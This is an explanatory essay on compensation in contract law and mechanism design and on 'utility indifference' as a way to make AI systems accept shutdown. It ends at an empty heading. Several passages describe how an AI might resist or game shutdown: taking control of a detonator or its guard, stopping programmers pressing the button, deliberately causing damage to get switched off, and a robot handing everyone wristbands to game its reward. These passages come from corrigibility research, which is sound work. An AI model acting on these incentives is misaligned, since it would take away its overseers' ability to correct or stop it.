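# Paying for indifference: compensation in contract law, mechanism design and AI shutdown

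## What does it mean to make someone indifferent by paying them?

An indifference payment is a sum that leaves its recipient equally well off whether or not some event happens. Courts use such payments to settle broken contracts. Economists use them in mechanism design, the study of rules for making joint decisions when each person knows things the others do not. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed using them to build capable AI systems that have no reason to resist when their operators want to switch them off. They would credit the system with whatever value it would lose through shutdown.

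### The caterer's sum

A caterer agrees to serve a wedding dinner for £10,000. The job will cost her £7,000, of which she has already spent £1,000 on things she cannot return or resell. If the dinner goes ahead, she makes £3,000. If the couple cancel and pay her nothing, she loses £1,000. If they cancel and pay her £4,000, she covers the £1,000 and keeps £3,000, the same profit she would have made from the dinner. The right sum is therefore the price minus the £6,000 she no longer has to spend. In legal terms, the couple are the promisor because they promised to take the dinner and pay for it, and the caterer is the promisee. The £3,000 is the baseline, an estimate of what she would have made without the cancellation.

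Regulators calculate compensation in roughly the same way. In *Advance payment and cancellation terms in the consumer contracts of wedding and event venue providers*, a letter from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Ashworth (2016) told venues that a fair charge reflects their net loss, after allowing for what they save by not providing the service or by finding another customer. If the caterer fills the empty date with a smaller job that earns her £1,500, the sum drops to £2,500.

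Suppose the contract gives her 10% too little, £3,600. Cancellation now leaves her with £2,600, so she would rather the wedding went ahead. There is a 50% chance that the couple will cancel. For £100 she can put on a tasting that will impress the couple and cut that chance to 10%. Her expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their chances, is £2,800 if she does nothing and £2,860 if she pays for the tasting, so she holds it.

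If the payment is 10% too high, at £4,400, cancellation leaves her with £3,400, which is more than she would make from serving the dinner. She can then gain by making the tasting go badly. If serving £100 worth of overcooked salmon raises the chance of cancellation to 90%, her expected value rises from £3,200 to £3,260.

At exactly £4,000 she ends up with £3,000 whatever the couple decide, and either tasting just costs her £100. She is indifferent in the sense that shifting the odds between the two outcomes does nothing for her, so she will give up nothing to shift them. If the sum is wrong, whether she interferes depends on the cost of interfering as well as the size of the error. Interference pays when the gap between the two outcomes, multiplied by the change in the odds, exceeds that cost. Had each tasting cost £200, she would have left the couple alone at £3,600 and at £4,400. The sum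 therefore needs to be far more exact for somebody with many cheap ways of influencing an event than for somebody with a few expensive ones, who can be a little overpaid or underpaid without much harm.

The example has so far treated profit as all the caterer cares about. Utility is a broader measure, a number that ranks outcomes by how much someone values them, all things considered. If she also expects photographs of this wedding to bring in later work worth £500 to her, she needs £4,500 rather than £4,000 to be indifferent. Market prices can be a poor guide to such values. In *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* (2003), the legal scholar Craswell gives the example of a collector who values an item at $250 when its market price is $50. A $50 payment would fall far short of making the collector indifferent to losing it.

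### Three reasons to pay

One reason to pay the caterer is that the couple broke their promise to her, and justice requires them to make good her loss, whatever effect the payment has on anyone's behaviour. Craswell observes that theories of corrective justice often treat this duty as an axiom. American courts describe their awards in similar terms. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, describes putting the promisee "in as good a position" as performance would have done.

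Another reason for compensation is that it makes the couple consider the caterer's loss when deciding whether to cancel, which they could ignore if cancelling were free. If they must pay £4,000, cancelling saves them £6,000, so they will cancel only if the dinner has become worth less than £6,000 to them, which is also what it would still cost to serve. The same logic applies to losses that might not happen. In another of Craswell's examples, a manufacturer sells a product with a 10% chance of a defect that costs the customer $200, an expected loss of $20 per sale. If the manufacturer must pay $200 for every defect, it will adopt better quality control whenever that costs less than $20 per product, which is when the improvement is worth having.

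Contract damages serve both of these aims. Mahoney (1997), in *Contract Remedies*, describes the standard award, expectation damages, as a sum sufficient in theory to make the promisee indifferent between the money and the performance. He also shows that it makes a seller considering breaking a contract take full account of the buyer's loss. In practice, he notes, various legal doctrines often hold awards below that level. Clarke–Groves payments, which charge each participant in a joint decision for the effect of their own report on everyone else, serve only the aim of making deciders count losses, because there is no broken promise or other wrong to put right.

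The remaining reason to pay someone is to keep them from trying to influence the decision beforehand. A caterer who will receive exactly £4,000 whatever the couple decides has no motive to charm or disgust them. In contract law, removing that motive is at most a welcome side effect.

In AI shutdown, the whole purpose of the "payment" is to remove the system's motive to interfere. A system that pursues almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection, and pointed out that the AI would only have to take control of the detonator or the guard before it defected. He suggested adjusting the system's goal so that it values the explosion and its absence equally,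 which leaves it nothing to gain by going after the guard. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, describes the general problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The "payment" is a number in the system's own scoring of outcomes, which *Human Control* (2023) describes as a carefully tuned compensatory reward. The tuning matters for the same reason as in the caterer's case. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that too low a reward for shutdown can give a system an incentive to stop its programmers from pressing the button, and too high a reward can give it an incentive to get the button pressed. In the second case, a system that cannot reach the button itself might do deliberate damage so that its programmers will press it.

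The three aims need not call for the same sum. Craswell discusses a couple whose photographer ruins their wedding pictures. They may feel the loss keenly and would want the photographer to take considerable care. But the loss leaves them with as much money as before, so they have little reason to pay a higher price in advance for the right to a large cash award. The amount needed to make the photographer careful is therefore larger than the amount the couple would choose to insure for. One remedy he considers is for the wrongdoer to pay the larger amount, the victim to receive the smaller one, and the public treasury to keep the difference. AI shutdown designs separate payment from compensation further, because the system receives a credit and nobody pays anything. The credit therefore does nothing to make operators weigh what they lose by switching the system off, and designers, unlike courts,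 can set its size entirely by its effect on the system.

### Where the payments go wrong

Anyone who sets an indifference payment has to deal with gaming, with disputes over the amount, and with sums that stop matching the loss.

Gaming is anything recipients do to trigger or enlarge a payment, such as the bad tasting. Moral hazard is a less deliberate kind, in which people behave differently because they are protected against a loss. Suppose the caterer can order fish now for £800, with no refund, or wait until just before the wedding and pay £1,000. If the odds of cancellation are even and she bears her own losses, she will wait, because ordering early saves £200 if the dinner happens but wastes £800 if it doesn't. If the couple must leave her as well off as the dinner would have, even an honest caterer will order early, because the couple bear the waste.

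Machines can produce the same pattern even when compensation isn't the aim. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people who wear them. If the robot is scored only on checking ages, it gives wristbands to the people who look old enough. If it is scored only on serving drinks correctly, it serves only people with wristbands. If the two scores are added together, it gives everyone a wristband, because its reward for serving drinks depends on customers having wristbands, which it can hand out itself.

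The amount can be disputed because there is more than one possible baseline. The Restatement recognises a promisee's interest in being put where performance would have put her, but also her interest in recovering reliance losses, meaning money she spent that is worth spending only if the other side keeps the promise. The caterer could claim £4,000 on the first measure or £1,000 on the second. Even an agreed principle does not always settle the amount. Craswell asks, for example, what an arsonist owes for burning down a house that another arsonist's fire would have destroyed anyway.

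One party may also have private information, meaning facts that the other cannot check. Only the caterer knows that she has £6,000 still to spend. If she says £5,000, her claim rises from £4,000 to £5,000. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), illustrates the temptation with Erika, who is selling a piano to Peter. At a price equal to her own valuation, she does not care whether he buys. At a slightly higher price, she gains if he buys and loses nothing if he does not, so she has a reason to overstate what the piano is worth to her. Peter has the opposite reason to understate. Suppose they name prices simultaneously and split the difference, and their valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At best, they will trade only when Peter values the piano at least 0.25 more than Erika does, and will lose every sale with a smaller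 benefit.

Regulators have good reason to distrust a claimant's own figures. In its *Unfair contract terms guidance* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority says a term is unlikely to be fair if it makes the seller's own signed statement of loss "conclusive proof" of the amount. It also warns against charges that count the same loss twice when combining costs and lost profit. If the caterer works out her lost profit without deducting the £1,000 she has already spent, and then bills for the £1,000 as well, she collects it twice.

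AI designers face a version of both problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) sets out the principle that a system that shuts down should receive the reward it estimates it would have received by continuing. The system that receives the reward therefore also makes the estimate, and it could do so from more than one point in time. If designers measure the expected reward from the point where the system has reached the shutdown button, the system may still do better by taking a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests instead using the reward the system would expect if it avoided shutdown.

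The sum that makes someone indifferent can change after everyone has accepted it. £4,000 was right on the day the caterer had spent £1,000. Once she has spent £3,000 that she cannot recover, she needs £6,000, and if she then finds the £1,500 replacement job, she needs £4,500. A fixed payment, set once in advance, does not adjust to these changes. A tracking payment is recalculated from her actual situation, but every recalculation reopens the argument about her costs, and she has a reason to influence the figures used. A sliding scale of charges that rise as the wedding approaches is a compromise, and the Competition and Markets Authority accepts such scales so long as the charge is unlikely to be disproportionate at any stage. The same choice arises for AI. In the simplest model that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system acts, learns whether the button has been pressed, and acts once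 more, so a designer can work out the matching reward in advance. A system that runs for months and takes on new tasks has prospects that keep changing, so a shutdown reward that matched them at the start could be too low or too high a week later.

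## How do courts price a broken promise?

Common-law courts start from the rule that someone who suffers from a breach of contract should, "so far as money can do it", be put in the situation that performance would have produced. Baron Parke, an English judge, stated the rule in *Robinson v Harman* (1848). In the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), Lord Reed noted that later judges have called it the "lodestar" and the "ruling principle", among other names.

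Parke's sentence is an instruction to courts. The American contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg restated it from the promisee's side as the indifference principle, under which remedies should leave promisees indifferent between performance and what a court gives them instead. In *Economic Aspects of Damages and Specific Performance Compared*, Friedmann regards both versions as statements of the purpose of damages, and argues that the rules courts apply often fail to achieve it.

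Courts come closest to making the promisee indifferent when he can buy a perfect substitute. Suppose a buyer has contracted for 50 tons of coal at $100 a ton, the market price rises to $130, and the seller refuses to deliver. A payment of $1,500 lets the buyer get the same coal elsewhere at no extra cost, and the court doesn't need to know how much he values it. Friedmann makes the same point about a buyer who agrees to pay $10,000 for a new car that he privately values at $12,000. If the seller backs out and an identical car is on sale for $10,500, the buyer loses only $500, because he can still get a car worth $12,000 to him. The loss is harder to value when there is no perfect substitute.

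### Three measures for one contract

The caterer's rival claims of £4,000 and £1,000 used the expectation and reliance measures respectively. In 1936 the American scholars Lon Fuller and William Perdue grouped these with a third measure, restitution, which returns to the promisee any benefit they have already given the other side.

An example from Mahoney shows how much these can differ. A seller agrees to build a machine for $250. The buyer spends $50, which he cannot get back, altering his factory to suit the machine, which would then be worth $375 to him. He also pays $100 of the price in advance, and then the seller backs out. Performance would have left him $75 better off than before he signed, but he is now $150 worse off.

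| Measure | Payment | Where it leaves the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $225 | $75 better off than before the contract |
| Reliance | $150 | Exactly where he started |
| Restitution | $100 | $50 worse off than before the contract |

Only the expectation payment makes him indifferent to the breach. The Restatement's formula, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, is the value the promisee lost, plus any other loss the breach caused, minus whatever he saves by not having to perform. Here that is $375 minus the $150 of the price he no longer has to pay.

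Expectation is usually the largest of the three sums, but a bad bargain can reverse the order. If the finished machine would have been worth only $220 to the buyer, performance would have left him $80 worse off. His expectation damages fall to $70, and a reliance payment of $150 would leave him better off than performance would have. The Restatement's commentary bases expectation on the value the contract would have had at the time for performance, not on what the promisee hoped for when he signed.

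Courts can confuse these measures when the loss is physical. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, a New Hampshire case from 1929, a surgeon allegedly promised George Hawkins "a hundred per cent good hand" if he agreed to a skin graft on his scarred palm. The trial judge told the jury to compensate Hawkins for his pain and for any injury beyond the one he started with, which is close to a reliance measure. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that damages should be the difference between the value to Hawkins of a good hand and the value of the hand he now had. The ordinary pain of the operation did not count, because he would have suffered it even if the surgery had succeeded. But the surgeon could owe damages even if he had left the hand no worse than before. The court did not explain how a jury should value a good hand.

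### A farm and a swimming pool

When someone does a job badly or leaves it unfinished, a court can award either the cost of putting the work right or the resulting loss in the property's value. The two figures are often similar, but in a few well-known cases they differed greatly.

In 1954 Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse leased their farm for five years to a company that planned to dig coal there from open pits. The company promised to do restoration work at the end of the lease, including filling the pits along the boundary so that fences could stand there. It took the coal but did not do the work. Expert witnesses estimated that the work would cost about $29,000, and the couple sued for $25,000. Even on the view of the evidence most favorable to the couple, the missing work had reduced the farm's value by only $300. The jury awarded $5,000, which was more than the whole farm would have been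 worth after restoration.

In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal and Mining Co* (1962), five of the nine justices of the Supreme Court of Oklahoma cut the award to $300. They accepted that damages are ordinarily measured by the cost of the work, but held that loss in value is the measure when the broken promise was incidental to the contract's main purpose and the benefit of keeping it is grossly out of proportion to the cost. They thought it highly unlikely that an ordinary owner would pay $29,000 for improvements worth $300. Justice Irwin, dissenting, pointed out that the couple had refused to sign the lease without the promise, and that the company could have estimated the cost when it agreed. He would have followed *Groves v. John Wunder Co.*, in which a Minnesota court allowed damages of $60,000 for unfinished work on land that would have been worth $12,160 with the work done.

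Neither $300 nor $29,000 is likely to have made the Peevyhouses indifferent between the money and the promised restoration. An award of $300 would do so only if they cared solely about the farm's market value, and their insistence on the clauses suggests that they cared about more. But it doesn't show how much they valued the restoration. If restoring the land was worth $4,000 to them, an award of $29,000 would have left them $25,000 better off than if the company had kept its promise.

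English judges later accepted a figure in between. Mr Forsyth, a householder in Kent, ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches, and the builders made it 9 inches too shallow. The trial judge found that the pool was safe to dive into and that the mistake had not reduced its value. The only practical way to correct the depth was to demolish the pool and build another for £21,560. The original had cost £17,797.40 with extras, according to the case note *Damages on Construction not as Agreed*. The judge awarded Forsyth £2,500 for "loss of amenity", meaning the lost pleasure of a deeper pool. The Court of Appeal instead awarded him the full £21,560.

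The House of Lords restored the £2,500 award in *Ruxley Electronics & Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995). Lord Jauncey reasoned that giving Forsyth the price of a new pool while he kept the existing one would be a "gratuitous benefit", not compensation. Lord Mustill rejected the idea that the court had to choose between £21,560 and nothing. In his view, the only measure is the loss the promisee has truly suffered. That loss includes what economists call consumer surplus, the amount by which a promise is worth more to the promisee than it adds to his wealth. If courts ignored it, a builder could disregard any instruction that didn't affect the market price.

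The £2,500 award was less well justified. The builders had not challenged the amount, and Lord Lloyd thought Forsyth was lucky to get so much. Friedmann objects that nobody tried to work out what the missing depth was worth to Forsyth, which could have been more than £2,500. Someone in his position might value the shallower pool at £10,000, or at nothing. If the pool he ordered was worth at least the £18,000 or so he had agreed to pay, his loss would then be at least £8,000.

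Similar reasoning helped the buyer in *Farley v Skinner* (2001), a House of Lords case. The buyer had asked a surveyor whether aircraft noise affected a house in Sussex, and the surveyor negligently reported that it was unlikely to. The buyer moved in, found the noise substantial, decided to stay, and claimed for the loss of amenity.

### Why awards tend to fall short

Lost profits raise a different problem, because they depend on events that never took place. Under the Restatement, promisees cannot recover losses they cannot show with sufficient certainty. Suppose a landlord breaks a promise to let a shop to a new bakery that could have made between nothing and £40,000 in its first year. The average might be £20,000, but a bakery with no trading record may be able to prove little or none of that. The doubt reduces the award even though the bakery's profits were as likely to be above the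 average as below it.

English courts are more forgiving. Lord Reed explained that the law does not require claimants to do the impossible, and that judges often have to estimate with what an earlier judge called "a sound imagination and the practice of the broad axe". The dispute before him involved One Step, a company that supported young people leaving care. When its founder sold her shares, she and a departing manager promised not to compete with the company for three years, but they broke that promise. Estimates of such losses can be wide, and One Step's accountant put them at £3.4 million to £4.6 million.

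The lower courts thought the lost business would be hard to trace, so they let the company claim the fee it could reasonably have charged for releasing the pair from their promise. Another of its experts put that fee at £5.6 million to £6.3 million. Lord Reed thought the fee was no easier to estimate than the lost profits, since the expert had started from the accountant's figures for those profits. A price agreed in advance also covers the risk of harm that may never happen, which he suggested was a reason against using it.

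According to the Restatement's commentary, expectation damages should in principle reflect the promisee's own values and "even his idiosyncrasies", but in practice the need for certainty and the rule that a loss must have been foreseeable often push courts towards a more objective figure. English courts generally refuse to compensate for hurt feelings over a broken contract, with exceptions for contracts whose purpose is pleasure, such as holidays. *A Dual Approach to Contract Remedies* (Knobler, 2012) reports that the public overwhelmingly regards breach as immoral and considers purely economic damages too low.

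The cost of going to court widens the gap. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. English courts usually order the loser to pay, but the winner rarely gets back the full bill. If the coal buyer has to spend an unrecoverable $600 to collect his $1,500, he ends up with $900 and would have preferred the coal. If collecting the money would cost more than $1,500, he has no reason to sue, and a seller who knows this can offer him very little. The shortfall is worst for small claims, where the lawyers' fees are large compared with the loss. Friedmann notes that the indifference principle holds only if the award also covers the time, energy and risk of litigation.

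These limits mostly leave promisees undercompensated, because each one excludes a real loss and courts do not usually add anything to make up for it. Courts also deduct losses that the promisee could reasonably have avoided. A promisee with ordinary tastes, good records and a market for substitutes may come close to indifference, but one who values the promise for unusual reasons will usually fall well short.

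Awards can also exceed the loss. Forsyth would have gained by keeping both his pool and the £21,560, and a release fee might have paid One Step for competition that did it little harm. Awards based on market prices can also be too high. Lord Bingham explained, in a later House of Lords case about the hire of a ship, that courts assume the injured party went promptly to the market if one was available. What the party actually did is ordinarily irrelevant. If the coal buyer waits two months and then pays only $110 a ton, his real loss is $500, but on this approach he still receives $1,500.

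### Ordering the promisor to perform

A court can order the promisor to keep the promise instead of putting a price on it, a remedy called specific performance. The promisee then gets what he was promised and does not have to prove to a judge what it is worth to him, whether in profit or in personal value. *The Efficiency of Specific Performance* argues that if this were the routine remedy, people would make more mutually beneficial agreements and make them more cheaply. After a breach, the parties could still bargain, and performance would tend to go to whoever valued it most.

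Some litigants clearly prefer a court order to damages. In *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores*, a supermarket chain closed an unprofitable shop that it had promised to keep open under a 35-year lease. The shopping centre's owners could easily have obtained damages, but they went to the House of Lords seeking an order to reopen the shop, and lost. Friedmann infers that they must have expected an order to be worth much more than damages. If they had been indifferent between the two, they would have had no reason to pay for the litigation.

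Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading speech, had several reasons for refusing. A court would struggle to supervise how a supermarket was run, and it would be oppressive to make people run a business under threat of punishment for contempt. He also worried that the owners could enrich themselves at the chain's expense if obeying the order cost the chain more than the closure had cost the owners.

The Peevyhouses' farm shows how that could happen. Suppose again that restoration was worth $4,000 to the couple and would have cost the company $29,000. If a court had ordered the company to do the work, both sides would have gained if the couple had released the company for any sum between those two figures. The couple would have had good reason to insist that the land was priceless to them, and the company could not have checked. The order would have spared the court from valuing the promise, but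 the parties would have had to value it themselves, with the same private information and the same temptation to exaggerate. If they had failed to agree, the company would have spent $29,000 on work worth $4,000 to the couple. In Forsyth's case, an order would have meant demolishing a usable pool.

Courts also cannot sensibly order performance of some promises. Judges will not force people into personal service, and an order that arrives late cannot restore the lost time. Knobler's example is an overbooked flight, which has too few seats for everyone who was promised one. He notes that American courts rarely order performance except in sales of real estate. He also cites a 1990 article which found that claimants in Europe seldom asked for such orders, even though they were easy to get. This is somewhat at odds with the public's stated preference for performance over money. One possible explanation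 is that by the time a case reaches court, many claimants have found a substitute or no longer want to deal with the other side.

### When the promisee is the only witness

No market price could measure what the missing depth was worth to Forsyth, and only he knew. Friedmann observes that the claimant's word is often the only direct evidence of this kind of loss, but that courts are unlikely to accept it as the measure. At best they award a "reasonable value", which may be quite different from the claimant's own. Lord Justice Ackner explained this reluctance in an earlier case, where the owner of a badly tiled roof wanted £1,229 to have it all retiled and received £250 because the defects were mostly cosmetic. If the owner were entitled to exactly what he had ordered, whatever it cost, he would be the "sole arbiter" of what was reasonable.

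Judges give weight to whether a claimant is likely to do the work. In *Radford v De Froberville*, a neighbour broke a promise to build a wall and argued that a prefabricated fence would do as well. The judge ruled for the claimant because the claimant genuinely intended to build the wall on his own land and it was reasonable to do so. Forsyth failed a similar test because the trial judge found that his stated plan to rebuild the pool would not last long after the lawsuit. Forsyth also offered a formal undertaking to spend any damages on a new pool, but Lord Lloyd gave it no weight because a claimant cannot create a loss in order to punish the other side.

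An undertaking to spend the builders' money on a deeper pool is weak evidence of what the depth is worth to the person giving it. Forsyth would have been more convincing if he had paid another contractor himself without knowing whether he would get the money back. Somebody who was exaggerating would be much less willing to take that risk, although so would an honest claimant who could not afford it. Friedmann draws a similar distinction between rebuilding if the damages cover it and rebuilding in any event.

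Courts can be generous to a claimant when the other side withholds the evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1721), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a shop to find out what it was. The shopkeeper gave him back the socket without the stone. The judge told the jury that unless the shopkeeper produced the stone, they should value it as the finest jewel that would fit the socket. That rule gives anyone hiding a less valuable stone a strong reason to produce it.

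Forsyth had no comparable evidence, even if he was telling the truth. For such claims, judges award a modest sum that a stranger would think reasonable. Claimants gain little by exaggerating, but those who really care a great deal about an extra nine inches of water have to bear most of the loss themselves.

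## Does compensation make people break only the right promises?

Expectation damages compensate the promisee, and they are also a price the promisor pays for breaking the promise. Since the 1970s, lawyers and economists have argued about whether that price leads people to break promises only when the goods or effort would be worth more elsewhere.

The argument usually starts with Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, who said in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract was just "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Holmes was describing how the law looks to a "bad man", someone who cares only about what will happen to him. Brooks (2006) points out in *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* that Holmes regarded breach as a wrong and had earlier denied that a legal duty exists if the law lets people buy their way out of it.

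In 1970 the American scholar Robert Birmingham argued that the law should encourage breach whenever the promisor could gain from it and still leave the promisee as well off as performance would have. Richard Posner's 1972 textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* brought this theory of efficient breach to a wide audience.

Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, explains that the theory also answered an old puzzle. Fuller and Perdue found it easy to explain why a court would repay a promisee's wasted spending, but harder to explain why it should also award him a profit he had never had. The economists replied that the promisor will take full account of the promisee's loss only if she has to pay for all of it, including the lost profit.

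### The dealer and the collector

Suppose a dealer agrees to sell a rare book for £100 to a buyer who values it at £120 and has not yet paid. Expectation damages are £20. If a collector then offers £135, the dealer can accept, pay the £20 and keep £115, more than the £100 she would get from the buyer. If the collector offers only £110, breaking the contract would leave her with £90, so she delivers the book. Her break-even point is an offer of £120, which is what the book is worth to the buyer. With a reliance payment, she would owe nothing, because the buyer has spent nothing, and she would break the contract for any offer above £100.

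The same reasoning applies when costs rise. In Klass's example, a manufacturer promises to sell goods for $10 a unit, and each unit is worth $12 to the buyer. If the cost of making them jumps to $11, the manufacturer loses $1 a unit by performing but would owe $2 by breaching, so it performs. If the cost jumps to $13, it would lose $3 by performing, so it breaches and pays the $2. Breaching is then the right decision, because the goods would cost more to make than they are worth to the buyer.

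These results depend on the court getting the buyer's value right. If the dealer expects a court to put that value at £105, she expects to pay only £5 in damages. She takes the £110 offer because it leaves her with £105 after damages. If the book is worth only £110 to the collector, it has gone to someone who values it £10 less than the buyer does. The dealer is £5 better off and the buyer is £15 worse off.

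Overestimating the buyer's value can stop the book from going to a collector who values it more. If the court's figure were £140, damages would be £40, and the dealer would turn down the collector's offer of £135. An error changes the dealer's decision only when the offer falls between the court's figure and the buyer's true value. A court that put the buyer's value at £115 would undercompensate him after a breach, but the dealer would still accept £135 and refuse £110.

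Courts have many reasons to set damages too low, as the previous section showed, so errors like the £105 one are probably more common. Two experiments in Lewinsohn-Zamir's *The Questionable Efficiency of the Efficient-Breach Doctrine* also suggest that courts systematically undercompensate promisees. The dealer must also decide whether to breach before any court has ruled, and Klass notes that one party rarely knows how much the other will lose from a breach.

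But a dealer who wants the buyer's future business, or worries about her reputation, may turn down the £110 even if a court would order her to pay only £5 in damages. Damages that are slightly too low may therefore do less harm between regular trading partners than between strangers.

Pricing is the wrong response to some breaches, even when the price is measured perfectly. If the buyer takes the book and refuses to pay, the breach moves nothing to a better use, and other dealers will become warier of giving credit. Klass quotes the economist Robert Cooter's rule of thumb that officials should set a price when they can measure the harm accurately but don't know how much of the behaviour is desirable, and should use deterrent penalties when they know what behaviour they want but can't measure the harm. In *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024) criticise the economic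 literature for grouping breaches together regardless of the promisor's motive.

### What renegotiation changes

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain with little trouble or expense, a legal right will end up with whoever values it most, no matter who starts with it. For contracts, this means the choice of remedy may have little effect on who ends up with the book.

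Suppose courts ordered dealers to deliver instead of awarding damages. If the collector offered £135, the dealer would pay the buyer to release her from the contract. The buyer would want at least £20, and the dealer could pay up to £35, so they might settle on £27.50. The collector would get the book, as he would if courts awarded damages.

Bargaining can also correct a court's mistake. If the court's figure is £105 and the collector offers £110, the dealer gains £5 by breaking the contract and the buyer loses £15. The buyer can offer the dealer an extra £10 to keep it. He then gets the book, but the court's error has cost him £10 because he pays £110 instead of £100.

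With the £135 offer, the collector gets the book under every rule below. The rules differ only in how they divide the £135 between the buyer and the dealer.

| Rule | Buyer ends up with | Dealer ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate damages | £20 | £115 |
| Damages based on a value of £105 | £5 | £130 |
| Order to deliver, then an even split | £27.50 | £107.50 |
| Dealer hands over her whole gain | £35 | £100 |

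Lawyers call the last of these remedies disgorgement. In *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, Markovits and Schwartz (2011) conclude that the theory of efficient breach is "vacuous" on its own assumptions. If bargaining is free and everyone is well informed, the book will end up with whoever values it most under any remedy, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer damages.

In practice, bargaining takes time and can fail. As with the Peevyhouses' farm, neither side knows the other's limit, and both have reason to bluff. If the buyer holds out for £30 and the dealer won't go above £25, she has to deliver, and they lose the £15 they could have shared. Bargaining is most likely to fail when there is little to share, when the outside offer is about to expire, or when the promisor needs releases from many people at once. If the collector's offer were £122, the £2 at stake could easily be worth less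 than an hour spent haggling.

An experiment in Bologna gives some idea of how often such bargains fail. In *Unbundling Efficient Breach* (2017), Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues put 158 people, mostly students, into anonymous pairs for 18 rounds of trading with real money at stake. A seller had promised a good for 90 tokens. It cost 80 to make and was worth 100 to the buyer, so each stood to gain 10. In two-thirds of the rounds, conditions then changed. In half of the sessions, for example, the seller's costs rose to 110 or an outsider offered 110 for the good. Cancelling the contract would then have made the pair 10 tokens better off in total, but both had to consent, and they had at most three offers in which to agree on compensation.

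The pairs cancelled in only 70.7% of these cases. Among those who tried to renegotiate, the success rate rose with practice, from 58.5% the first time a change occurred to 81.0% the last time. The early figure may better represent people who rarely deal with a broken contract. But players had only 30 seconds to make an offer and 10 seconds to accept one, and more time might have produced more deals.

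Damages avoid the need for a bargain but require someone to value the buyer's loss. For goods with a ready substitute, like the coal, neither problem is serious, because either side can buy a replacement. The choice of remedy matters most for unusual goods like the rare book, where the parties have nobody else to deal with. Klass reports that decades of theory, with very little data, have not settled which remedy is cheaper overall. He quotes an older warning that a writer can get almost any answer by choosing which costs to include.

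### Who should keep the gain?

Many critics object to the theory on moral grounds. Friedmann's *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989) was among the first to attack it at length. In Klass's summary of this criticism, someone who promises to deliver a book makes no exception for better offers. Breaking the promise is still wrong if she pays compensation, and the law should not encourage people to do wrong. Accurate damages also let the dealer keep the whole £15 gain from her breach.

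Markovits and Schwartz, who defend damages, accept that this looks awkward and observe that the law has no doctrine of efficient theft. If a thief took the book from the buyer's house, sold it for £135 and posted the buyer £120, nobody would defend the theft on the ground that the book had gone to someone who valued it more.

Brooks tries to answer the moral objection without giving up efficiency. Under his "efficient performance hypothesis", once the dealer tries to back out, the buyer may either insist on delivery or demand the gain the dealer would make by selling elsewhere. If the collector has offered £135, the buyer takes the £35 payment, because the book would leave him only £20 better off. If the offer is £110, the payment is only £10, so he insists on the book. The book goes to the right person both times, as it would with accurate damages, but the buyer now makes the decision and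 keeps the gain.

*A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (Kraus 2007), a published reply, questions both the morality and the economics of this proposal. Kraus argues that even if breaking a promise is wrong, it does not follow that courts should compel people to keep it. The parties may want the law to require only a payment and leave the rest to conscience. They might also agree from the start that paying instead is acceptable. Kraus accepts that if most people making contracts would prefer a right to performance, that would be a good reason to give them one.

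His economic objections concern proof and effort. The buyer knows what the book is worth to him, even if he has trouble convincing a judge. To claim the dealer's gain, however, he must prove what she would have made from delivering the book and what she could have made from her best alternative, neither of which he can observe. A dealer who expects to lose most of any gain also has less reason to look for a collector. Brooks suggests reimbursing reasonable search costs, but Kraus replies that the dealer still won't pursue a better offer unless the buyer agrees to let her keep some of the profit.

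The point about effort is persuasive, since sellers are usually better placed than buyers to find other customers. The objection about proof depends more on the facts. A buyer would struggle to establish a factory's costs, which may be buried in its accounts. But Brooks is right that a seller's figures will sometimes be easier to check. The collector's offer may be in writing, while the buyer's £120 is a private valuation that would be hard to prove. Forsyth could not prove what nine inches of water were worth to him either.

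### A promise to deliver or pay

Markovits and Schwartz answer the moral objection differently. They argue that a commercial contract is typically a promise either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what he would have gained from them. A dealer who sells to the collector and pays the £20 has therefore kept her promise. She breaks it only if she neither delivers nor pays, and such a breach is never efficient.

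Why would a buyer agree to a contract that lets the dealer keep the whole £15? They answer that he gets his share through a lower price. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a £135 offer. If the buyer has a right to delivery, he can expect to collect an extra £7.50 when the offer comes, which is worth £1.50 on average. A dealer who can simply pay damages keeps that money, so competition with other dealers should push her price down from £100 to £98.50. On average, the buyer comes out £21.50 ahead under either contract. The contract with damages also spares both sides the haggling, so they have a reason to prefer it.

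The argument works best where sellers compete and buyers know what they are giving up. It also needs damages that match the buyer's gain. A dealer who owes £20 but pays £5 has neither delivered the book nor paid its equivalent, so the argument is a better defence of the awards courts aim for than of those they often make.

People also may not understand their contracts this way. Markovits and Schwartz quote the English jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote in 1881 that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat, not insurance against going without one. According to the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American business, the essential purpose of a commercial contract is actual performance. Markovits and Schwartz limit their claim to business dealings and agree that it would be a mistake to offer a friend $50 in compensation for cancelling a dinner.

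### Do people think paying is good enough?

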